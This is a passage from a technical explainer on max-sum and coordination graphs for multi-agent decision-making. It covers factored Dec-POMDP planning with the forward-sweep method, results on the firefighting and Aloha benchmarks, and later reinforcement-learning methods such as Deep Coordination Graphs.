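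## Does it still work when decisions are repeated over time?

When a team acts repeatedly, each agent learns something new at every step, so its number of types keeps growing. In the published tests, Max-sum could still find good policies for hundreds of agents, but only for up to six steps and with estimated payoffs.

### The model

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) extends the cooperative Bayesian game to many steps. The world has a state that the agents can't see. At each step every agent takes an action, the team receives a reward that depends on the state and the joint action, and the state changes at random with known probabilities. Each agent then receives a private observation. The agents aim to maximise the expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

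An agent can base its action on everything it has seen so far, so its policy gives an action for every possible sequence of observations. These sequences can leave out the agent's past actions, since those follow from the policy and the observations. With two possible observations and six steps, an agent has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 sequences. With two actions, it has 2⁶³ policies, or about 9 × 10¹⁸.

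In a factored Dec-POMDP, the state consists of several variables, and the reward is a sum of local rewards that each depend on a few variables and a few agents. The standard example is sequential firefighting. Agents stand in a row with a house on either side of each, and every house has a fire level. At each step, each agent goes to the house on its left or its right. A house's next fire level depends on its current level, the levels next door and the number of agents who come. The team's penalty for each house is its expected new level. Each agent then observes the house it visited, with the same chances of seeing flames as in the generalised firefighting tests.

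### Each step as a one-shot game

If the agents' decisions for all earlier steps are fixed, the next step is a cooperative Bayesian game. An agent's type is its action-observation history, the list of what it has done and seen so far. The model and the earlier decisions determine the probability of each joint type. The payoff is the expected reward from this step to the end.

Oliehoek and colleagues work out the second and last step of a problem with three agents and four houses. If agents 1 and 2 both saw flames in the first step, the expected loss at house 1 is 0.25 if agent 1 goes there and 1.10 if it doesn't. At house 2, it is 0 if both agents go there, 0.55 if one does and 1.60 if neither does. The total expected loss at these two houses is therefore 0.80 if agent 1 goes to house 1 and agent 2 goes to house 2, and 1.10 if both go to house 2. Agent 2's choice also affects house 3, which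 it shares with agent 3.

At the last step, the payoff is the immediate reward. At earlier steps, it must also include future rewards, which depend on what the agents do later. Solving the games one after another gives the best joint policy if the payoffs come from an optimal value function, meaning the expected rewards when the team plays optimally from then on. But computing that function requires knowing the optimal policy we are trying to find.

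The parts of an optimal value function also involve more agents at earlier steps, because a fire that one agent ignores now can reach another agent's houses later. With five firefighters, the payoff at the last step splits into four functions of two agents each. One step earlier, the optimal value function splits into two functions of four agents each, and one step before that it is a single function of all five.

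No fast method can avoid these difficulties in general. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, and Rabinovich and colleagues proved in 2003 that finding a policy within a fixed error of the best one is too. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions we can check in exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The hardness result for one-shot games depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. The results differ partly because a short description of a Dec-POMDP can define a last-step game with exponentially many types.

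### The forward sweep

Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2013), in *Approximate Solutions for Factored Dec-POMDPs with Many Agents*, gave up guarantees to handle large teams. Their method, factored forward-sweep policy computation, relies on four approximations to be feasible. It solves the game for the first step, uses the solution to build the game for the second, and continues to the last step without revising earlier decisions.

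The user fixes in advance the scope of each local payoff function, meaning the agents it involves. In the main tests, every step uses the scopes of the immediate reward, which are pairs of neighbours in firefighting. This is exactly right when no agent can affect another's part of the state or another's observations. Otherwise it relies on an agent's influence fading with distance.

**Payoffs from smaller problems.** Q_MDP, a common payoff estimate for small problems, assumes that a single controller will see the state from the next step on. For a large team, that controller's problem is too hard to solve. Its value function would also involve the whole team after only one step of backward induction, because the controller chooses everyone's action based on the full state.

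Oliehoek and colleagues instead use transfer planning, which takes the payoffs from a smaller version of the task. For five firefighters and six houses, they solve the problem with two firefighters and three houses and use its values for every neighbouring pair. For firefighters 3 and 4, firefighter 3 takes the role of the first firefighter in the small problem and firefighter 4 takes the role of the second.

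The sum of these payoffs does not estimate the team's value. The four small problems contain twelve houses in total, but the real one has only six, so houses in the middle count up to three times. Each small problem also leaves out the help that neighbours outside the pair might give. The method only needs the payoffs to rank the joint actions correctly, but this isn't guaranteed.

Computing the probabilities of the local joint types exactly would require tracking the joint distribution of all the houses and all the agents' histories. The method instead approximates these probabilities with the factored frontier algorithm, which keeps a separate distribution for each house and each agent's history and updates them step by step.

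If an agent's history were truly independent of the fire levels, seeing flames would tell it nothing about where the fires are. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore update the houses first, then calculate the probability of each history given the fire levels. They use this result to compute the payoffs before separating the distributions again.

The method solves each game with max-sum on the agent-type graph. At the sixth step of firefighting, an agent has 32 histories. A decision rule assigns one action to each history, so the agent has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules, which makes the agent graph too large to use. The agent-type graph needs 1,024 factors, each with four entries, for each pair of neighbours.

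### Tests against known optima

The tests used sequential firefighting and a problem called Aloha, in which neighbouring islands broadcast radio messages to their own populations. Each island has a queue of messages and decides at each step whether to send one. If two neighbours send at once, their messages collide. The team's reward drops by 1 per step for every queued message. Aloha is harder than firefighting because each island has three possible observations instead of two, and some payoff functions involve three islands.

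Each method had one hour per problem, and Oliehoek and colleagues estimated the value of each policy from 10,000 simulated runs. An exact solver found the optimum for firefighting with two agents up to six steps and with three agents up to four steps. The forward sweep matched the optimum in every case when it used the Q_BG payoff estimate, which assumes that the agents will know each other's past observations but not the latest ones. With the cruder Q_MDP estimate, it came close. Even the two-agent problems were a real test of max-sum, since their agent-type graph for the sixth step has 961 independent cycles.

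The method also matched every known optimum in Aloha, but this is weaker evidence because a policy in which each island always does the same thing, whatever it observes, was optimal for three islands and nearly optimal for four.

Tests with larger teams compared the forward sweep with other approximate methods. In five-step firefighting with up to ten agents, it did at least as well as the cross-entropy method and a version of the sweep that solves each game by alternating maximisation, except with four agents. The cross-entropy method ran out of memory beyond five agents. In three-step Aloha with three to seven islands, the forward sweep matched or nearly matched the best method on every layout. With three islands it was slower than alternating maximisation, because every agent affects all the others and the sweep has no independence to exploit.

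### A thousand agents

Oliehoek and colleagues then increased the number of firefighters until they ran out of memory. The table gives the largest team solved for each horizon, along with the size of the game at the last step:

| Steps | Largest team | Histories per agent | Decision rules per agent | Factors per linked pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
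| 4 | 750 | 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 5 | 300 | 16 | 65,536 | 256 |
| 6 | 100 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 1,024 |

Earlier methods for general Dec-POMDPs had handled at most about 20 agents. Running time here grew linearly with the number of agents. As in the one-shot tests, it is strange that memory was the limit, because for 100 agents and six steps the factors of the last game contain about 400,000 numbers, or roughly 3 megabytes. Better software could probably handle larger problems.

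Nobody knows the optimum for teams of this size. Oliehoek and colleagues found that the team lost about as much over six steps as over five, which means that hardly any fires were left by then. Because the optimal policies for small teams show the same pattern, the researchers conclude that the policies for large teams are probably close to optimal. These policies do put the fires out, but a better one might do so sooner, and most of the loss occurs in the early steps. The linear relaxation wouldn't settle this, since it bounds the value of each one-shot game, not of the whole sequence.

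### Where the errors come from

A poor final policy could be the fault of max-sum, the payoffs, the scopes, the probabilities or the refusal to revise earlier steps. The tests that vary one of these at a time point mostly to the payoffs:

| What changed | Effect on the team's reward |
|---|---|
| Exact instead of approximate probabilities, 2 to 6 agents | Little or none, except with 4 agents, where either version could be better |
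| Larger scopes instead of immediate-reward scopes, 3 and 5 agents | Often none; otherwise slightly better or slightly worse |
| Alternating maximisation instead of max-sum | The same or worse |
| Q_BG instead of Q_MDP in the small problem | From near-optimal to optimal in firefighting |
| Other payoff estimates instead of transfer planning | Sometimes slightly better, sometimes much worse |
| Permission to revise earlier steps | Better for some payoff estimates |

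The comparison of Q_BG with Q_MDP is the clearest. The two versions differed only in their payoffs, and one reached the optimum, so the small loss in the other must come from its payoffs. The last row also fits this explanation, because the right payoffs would need no revision.

The other two methods for estimating payoffs were a regression that fits local payoffs to the Q_MDP values of the whole problem, and an approximate form of dynamic programming. The regression was slightly better than transfer planning with five and six firefighters, but it failed badly with four, where its equations were numerically unstable, and it was too slow for large teams. The instability also explains the odd results with four agents in the first row, which used the regression's payoffs. Dynamic programming was slower than transfer planning and gave much worse policies in firefighting.

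Max-sum is harder to test in isolation because, as Oliehoek and colleagues point out, no other method can solve the games that arise with large teams. The evidence that max-sum solves these large games well comes from small games and from the one-shot experiments, where it was nearly optimal.

### Histories multiply with every step

Each step multiplies the number of possible histories by the number of possible observations. In Aloha, an island has 27 possible histories after three observations, so a payoff function involving three islands needs 27³ = 19,683 factors. After two more observations, it needs about 14 million. In firefighting, a pair of neighbours would need 262,144 factors at the tenth step and about 275 billion at the twentieth.

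The usual remedy is to group each agent's histories and choose one action for each group. Grouping two histories loses no value if they imply the same probabilities for the state and for the other agents' histories. Other methods merge histories whose payoffs are merely similar, which saves more computation but can lose value. With a constant number of groups per step, the running time grows only linearly with the horizon. Oliehoek and colleagues left clustering to future work, partly because another approximation would have made the errors harder to trace.

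In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) let agents remember only their last few observations, at most three in practice, and merge these memories when doing so loses nothing. Their planner searches for a policy by fixing one action at a time. To judge the policy, they compute an upper bound on the achievable value by assuming that the agents learn the state every few steps. For a problem in which two robots push boxes for 100 steps, the policy's value is within 1% of the bound.

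With a window of three observations, a firefighter would have at most eight types at every step. That is as many as it has at the fourth step, where the forward sweep handled 750 agents. Combining the two methods therefore looks promising, but nobody seems to have published a test with large teams.

### Where solvers stand now

Most recent work on Dec-POMDPs has aimed at longer horizons rather than larger teams. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives each agent a fixed number of memory states instead of a growing history. At each step, an agent uses its current observation and memory state to pick an action and its next memory state.

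Their algorithm improves one agent's policy at a time, like alternating maximisation, with two changes to avoid poor equilibria. It starts by giving extra weight to high rewards and gradually removes that weight, and it moves each policy only partway towards the best response. In one of their examples, two agents earn 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 otherwise. If each initially chooses A 90% of the time, ordinary best responses lead them to A, while the extra weight on high rewards leads them to B.

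The running time is polynomial in the sizes of the model and the agents' memories. This doesn't conflict with NEXP-completeness, because the algorithm only promises a local optimum among policies with limited memory. The table compares its results with those of Koops and colleagues:

| Problem | Steps | Koops and colleagues | Two memory states | More memory states | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
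| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 120.3 | 152.0 (four) | 206.4 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,352.2 | 2,421.3 (four) | 2,453.4 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 234.1 | 252.6 | 253.9 (three) | 265.7 |
| Recycling robots | 2,000 | 6,154.9 | 6,154.6 | | |

Memory matters a great deal in Dec-Tiger, where two agents must open doors based on unreliable observations. Agents that reacted only to their latest observation scored −123. But in box pushing and the Mars problem, such agents did nearly as well as agents with memory. Sinha and colleagues conclude that these large benchmarks are easier than they look and that the field needs problems that require more memory.

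Other solvers relax the model or restrict it:

- *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) presents an exact planner for teams that can communicate some of the time, and it still relies on lossless clustering of histories.
- *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* introduces test problems with millions of states and thousands of observations per agent, but its solver requires deterministic actions and observations.
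- *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) describes the dominant exact approach, in which a central planner chooses rules for all the agents at once, and proposes choosing them in sequence instead.

None of this work seems to have tested general Dec-POMDPs with hundreds of agents, so the 2013 results still appear to cover the largest teams for planners of this kind. The long-horizon results are mostly for teams of two.

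### Planners that pool observations

If the agents can share all their observations instantly and without error, a central controller can choose their actions, which makes the problem easier. The planner of Galesloot and colleagues works in this setting. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) uses policies computed for this easier problem instead of solving the Dec-POMDP directly.

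The number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the size of the team. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (Amato and Oliehoek, 2014) addresses this in an online planner, which plans during the task by simulating possible futures from the current situation. An ordinary online planner records the average result of every joint action. This one instead scores each combination of actions for each linked pair of agents. The score is the average total reward when the pair took that combination, plus a bonus if the combination has rarely been tried. At each simulated step, the planner uses variable elimination or max-sum to find the joint action with the highest sum of scores. For ten firefighters with three actions each, it keeps statistics for 81 pairs of actions instead of 59,049 joint actions.

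Each pair's average includes rewards that other agents earned, so the sum counts some rewards more than once. Amato and Oliehoek prove that this does no harm in a one-shot choice if the pairs don't overlap and the simulations choose each pair's actions independently. When pairs overlap, the loss is small if the shared agents' actions have little effect on the other pairs' rewards.

In ten-step firefighting with four agents, the ordinary planner overtook the factored versions once it had enough simulations. With ten agents, it did only slightly better than acting at random, while the factored versions did much better. Galesloot and colleagues improved how the planner estimates the hidden state and reached 64 agents in firefighting and six, up from two, in a problem where robots collect rock samples.

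They compared max-sum with variable elimination as the way to choose the joint action. Max-sum earned much higher rewards in firefighting, but elimination was better at collecting rock samples and at capturing a moving target. These results are weak evidence about which method maximises better, because the graphs were either lines or separate pairs of agents. On such graphs both methods find the best joint action, provided that max-sum runs long enough and breaks ties consistently. The differences may come from how each method chooses among tied actions early in the search, or from how many simulations it can run in the 5 or 15 seconds allowed per step. The comparison did not include denser graphs, where elimination becomes slow and max-sum is no longer guaranteed to find the best joint action.

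## Does it still work when the payoffs are learned?

The planners described so far had a model or a simulator of the task. Without one, a team can estimate its payoffs by trial and error and let max-sum choose joint actions from the estimates. This has worked well in teams of eight to ten agents. In one test with fifteen agents or more, max-sum chose poor joint actions often enough to spoil the learning too. Nearly all of this work lets the agents share information while they act, which makes the problem easier than a cooperative Bayesian game.

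### From tables to neural networks

The usual starting point is Q-learning. The learner keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards a learning target:

target = reward + γ × max Q(next situation, next action)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A team's action is a joint action, and eight agents with six actions each have about 1.7 million possible joint actions.

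A coordination graph keeps Q manageable by splitting it into a sum of small terms, one for each linked pair of agents. Kok and Vlassis used this idea in their 2006 method, sparse cooperative Q-learning, and found the joint action with the highest sum using max-sum. They stored every payoff in a table over states and actions, which limited the method to small problems.

Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, replaced the tables with neural networks. In their method, DCG, the value of a joint action is

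Q(τ, a) = average over agents of f(aᵢ | τᵢ) + average over linked pairs of g(aᵢ, aⱼ | τᵢ, τⱼ)

Here τᵢ is agent i's private history of observations and actions. The function f scores an agent's own action, and g scores the actions of a pair. All agents share one network for f and all pairs share one for g, so each pair's experience helps train the payoffs for the others. When agents have many actions, a low-rank approximation shrinks the output of g. In a StarCraft battle with 13 actions per agent, it replaces a table of 169 payoffs with as few as 26 numbers.

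At each step, the agents run a fixed number of rounds of max-sum, normalise the messages and keep the best joint action found. Training uses the same procedure to find the maximum in the learning target.

### An easier problem than acting in silence

A controller or one of the two agents must know both histories to compute g. Max-sum messages then spread the influence of these histories through the graph, so an agent's action can depend on what distant teammates have seen, which is impossible in a cooperative Bayesian game.

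In the two-firefighter game, a learned coordination graph would need only the row of the payoff table for the sightings that occurred. It would have two variables and one factor, and the team could earn the pooled value of 3.121 instead of 3.10. In the CHSH game, the players could win every time if they broke ties together.

In larger teams, agents share only part of their information, because each payoff depends on the histories of just two agents. The best value DCG can reach lies between that of the best silent policy, which the individual terms alone can express, and the pooled value.

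Böhmer and colleagues designed DCG for tasks where a central or distributed controller is possible, such as power grids and taxi fleets. In one of their experiments, eight agents hunt eight prey on a ten-by-ten grid, and each sees only the five-by-five area around it. At every step a coin toss decides whether the reward for catching prey is 1 or -1, and an indicator in a random corner shows the result. Agents that act only on their own observations can at best herd prey towards that corner. With DCG, one agent can watch the indicator while the others hunt, because their payoffs depend on its observations. DCG came close to the best possible reward, and all the independent methods did much worse. The experiment measures the benefit of communication, so it doesn't show that max-sum would find better policies for agents that can't communicate.

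### Why pairwise payoffs help learning

Pairwise payoffs can also help when no agent needs another's observations. In a second version of the hunt, two agents next to a prey must try to catch it at the same moment. Success earns 10, and a lone attempt brings a penalty. Early in training the agents act at random. If a partner picks each of its six actions equally often, it joins in one time in six, and with a penalty of 2 the average reward for trying is 10/6 − 5/6 × 2 = 0. A method that scores each agent's action separately learns that catching is not worth the risk, so the agents stop trying. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. A pairwise payoff avoids it by scoring "both try" separately from "only one tries".

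In the experiments, value decomposition networks (VDN), which add up individual scores, did as well as DCG when there was no penalty. They became unreliable as the penalty grew and failed completely at penalties of 1.5 and above. At a penalty of 2, DCG with every pair of agents linked solved the task in every run. With the agents linked only in a line, ring or star, some runs came close to the optimum and others earned nothing. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the successful catches early in training all happened between agents that shared no payoff function.

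This is a reason to link every pair, but a complete graph is also the hardest kind for max-sum. With eight agents, it has 28 pairs and 21 independent cycles.

### Errors in the action and in the target

When max-sum misses the best joint action, the team takes a worse action and gathers less useful experience. The learning target is also wrong, because it uses the value of max-sum's choice instead of the true maximum. This error can build up because later targets are computed from earlier ones. If max-sum falls short by ε at every step, the estimated values can be off by as much as ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at the common setting of γ = 0.99.

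Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, measured how often max-sum fails to find the best joint action. They generated 1,000 complete graphs with random payoffs for each size from 2 to 18 agents, with three actions per agent, and compared max-sum with a search through all joint actions. As the number of agents grew, max-sum found the best joint action on a steadily smaller share of graphs, and the average loss in value rose. They ran max-sum for 100 iterations, while earlier learning methods usually ran fewer than 10. However, the version they describe uses no damping and returns the last joint action instead of the best one found, so the results probably understate what max-sum can do.

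They then tested learned payoffs in a one-step game with k groups of three agents. Each agent that takes action B incurs a penalty of 0.5, and the team earns 2.5 if all three members of a group take it, for a net gain of 1. In each round, only one random group has B available to all its members. After 150,000 rounds of training, DCG earned low rewards with five or more groups (15 or more agents). It increasingly often chose joint actions that were not the best under its own payoff estimates, so at least part of the failure came from the maximisation.

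A test on Aloha, the broadcasting problem from the last section, better isolates the effect of max-sum. Yang and colleagues trained DCG on ten islands, with links only between neighbours, and then replaced max-sum with a search through all 1,024 joint actions. The best performance during training rose. Because the search replaced max-sum both in acting and in the targets, the test doesn't show which of the two errors lowered performance more.

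### Learning which agents to link

One response is to remove links that matter little. In *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) measure how much a pair's payoff varies with one agent's action while the other's stays fixed. At each step they keep only the links with the largest variance. They prove a lower bound on the probability that removing a link leaves max-sum's choice for the two agents unchanged, and the bound rises as the variance falls. Their method typically halved communication and did significantly better than dense and fixed graphs on their benchmark of six coordination tasks.

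A payoff can have high variance even when two agents don't need to coordinate. If it depends only on agent 2's action, for example, agent 2 can choose well alone. The rule therefore keeps some links that the individual scores could replace. Wang and colleagues reduce this waste by penalizing the variance during training.

Yang and colleagues go further and allow only graphs on which fast algorithms find the exact maximum. The team picks a new graph at every step, as though an extra agent had the graph as its action, and learns the values of these choices along with the payoffs. The table compares their two kinds of graph with the complete graph for a team of 20:

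| Graph | Linked pairs | Finding the best joint action | Choosing the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 190 | NP-hard, so max-sum approximates it | No choice to make |
| Tree | 19 | Exact and fast | Greedy rule, may miss the best tree |
| Separate pairs | 10 | Exact and fast | Exact and fast |

In the game with groups of three, the tree version reached the best possible reward at every size up to 21 agents. With 20 agents hunting prey, the method came close to the optimum, and rival methods fell short by more than twice as much. On a task with 15 sensors, it earned over twice as much as the best rival. These results are consistent with the failures of sparse graphs in the earlier hunt, because those graphs were fixed. If the links change from step to step, every pair has a chance to learn its payoff. However, this requires an extra maximisation over graphs, which tends to make the learned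 values too high. Yang and colleagues had to correct for this, and training sometimes collapsed without the correction.

Another option is to drop explicit maximisation. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a neural network that learns how strongly each pair of agents should influence each other, then computes values or actions directly. Max-sum also cannot be used if the network combines payoffs in a more complicated way than adding them, as *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) notes.

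### Learning with a safety constraint

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses damped max-sum in a task where 3 to 10 simulated agents must spread out over an equal number of landmarks while avoiding collisions. For each pair of agents, a shared network estimates future coverage and collisions for each of 625 joint actions. The agents add the two estimates, with a weight λ on collisions, and run ten iterations of max-sum with a damping factor of 0.3. If one action scores 10 for coverage and −5 for collisions and another scores 9 and −1, the agents prefer the first at λ = 0 and the second at λ = 0.5. The user can change λ after training to trade coverage for safety.

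Amaya-Corredor and colleagues don't use max-sum to compute their learning targets. They compute each pair's target as if the pair could choose its own best next joint action, even though its members also belong to other pairs. This keeps max-sum's errors out of the targets but introduces another kind of error. Suppose agent 2 can earn 1 with agent 1 by going left, or 1 with agent 3 by going right. The two pairs' best payoffs add up to 2, but the team can earn only 1. The paper proves a bound on the error in the learned values that includes a term for max-sum, but in its algorithm max-sum can affect those values only through the experience it generates.

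With three agents, moderate values of λ gave 70–82% coverage at 93–99% safety. At every team size, the best settings of λ matched or beat the coverage of five other methods at the same level of safety. DCG, one of the five, also uses max-sum, so the advantage over it must come from other parts of the design, such as the sweep over λ, since each trained model of the other methods gave only one balance between coverage and safety. With ten agents, MAPPO, which has no coordination graph, reached similar coverage at some settings, but its results varied much more between evaluation runs.

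Amaya-Corredor and colleagues call max-sum's choices near-optimal for up to ten agents. This is hard to verify for the largest team because it has about 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions. They also describe execution as fully decentralised, meaning that no agent needs the whole team's state. The agents still exchange messages before every action, and the two agents in each pair know each other's positions and speeds.

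### Letting agents choose in turn

Agents can also coordinate by choosing one after another and seeing some of the earlier choices. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) proves when this leads to the best joint policy. Its example has three agents in a row, each choosing 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1, and neither outcome improves if one agent switches alone. But if agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and agent 3 sees agent 2's, agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow.

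If agents 1 and 3 choose without seeing each other's choices and agent 2 then sees both, the team can remain stuck at 1.2. The theorem requires each agent to see the choice of every earlier agent linked to it or to a later agent. Here agent 3 would have to see agent 1's choice, because agent 1 is linked to agent 2, who chooses later. When this condition holds, a joint policy is optimal if no agent can improve it, given the choices that agent sees and the way later agents respond.

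An agent must see at least the choices that variable elimination would tabulate when removing it. That means one earlier choice in a row of agents and all earlier choices in a complete graph, so this method also scales poorly to dense graphs. The theorem assumes that every agent sees the full state, so it does not cover private information.

Ding and colleagues tested letting agents see others' choices in two tasks where agents see only part of the state. With nine traffic signals, this gave only a slight advantage over independent choice, while DCG was sensitive to its settings and had trouble converging. On a hard StarCraft map, they added the idea to QMIX, which combines individual scores through a network that never lowers the total when an agent's score rises. QMIX did better when agents saw a few earlier choices, but worse when they saw all of them. DCG on a complete graph did about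 as well as QMIX with all earlier choices visible, and it did worse on a sparse graph that the researchers designed by hand.

They suggest that max-sum becomes less accurate as a graph loses links. That seems unlikely as a general explanation, because max-sum is exact on trees if it runs long enough. Too few iterations could be the problem, since a message travels only one link per iteration. The hand-made graph could also have left out pairs that needed to coordinate, as may have happened in the hunting experiments.

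### Where max-sum adds little

Pairwise payoffs add little on many tasks. Böhmer and colleagues tested DCG on six StarCraft maps, and on almost all of them it performed about as well as VDN, which uses independent scores and needs no messages. With an extra term that used the full state during training, DCG beat QMIX on two maps and lost to it on another. They conclude that these battles probably don't suffer from relative overgeneralisation. For tasks without that problem, independent scores are simpler.

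*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the communication but replaces max-sum with a network that treats each agent's possible actions as nodes. The network uses attention, a learned weighting, to summarise how these actions fit together, and each agent then chooses using its own observation and this summary. On coordination games with limited observations and penalties for clashes, the method succeeded 80–95% of the time, compared with 10–25% for the other learning methods tested.

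They argue that independent policies cannot meet requirements such as "exactly two of five drones must climb". If each drone climbs independently with the same probability, the team succeeds at most 34.6% of the time. But a team that can tell its drones apart can assign two of them to climb without communicating. The argument applies when the drones must all follow the same rule, or when which two should climb depends on information that no single drone has.

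The drone example also shows a weakness of max-sum. Pairwise payoffs can express the requirement that exactly two of the five drones climb, with a reward of 3 for each drone that climbs and a penalty of 2 for each pair that both climb. The total payoff is 3 if one drone climbs, 4 if two climb and 3 if three climb. But if the messages start at zero, every drone receives the same messages and all five make the same decision, which is always wrong. In a trained network, small differences between the drones' histories can lead them to decide differently, but nothing guarantees that exactly two will climb.
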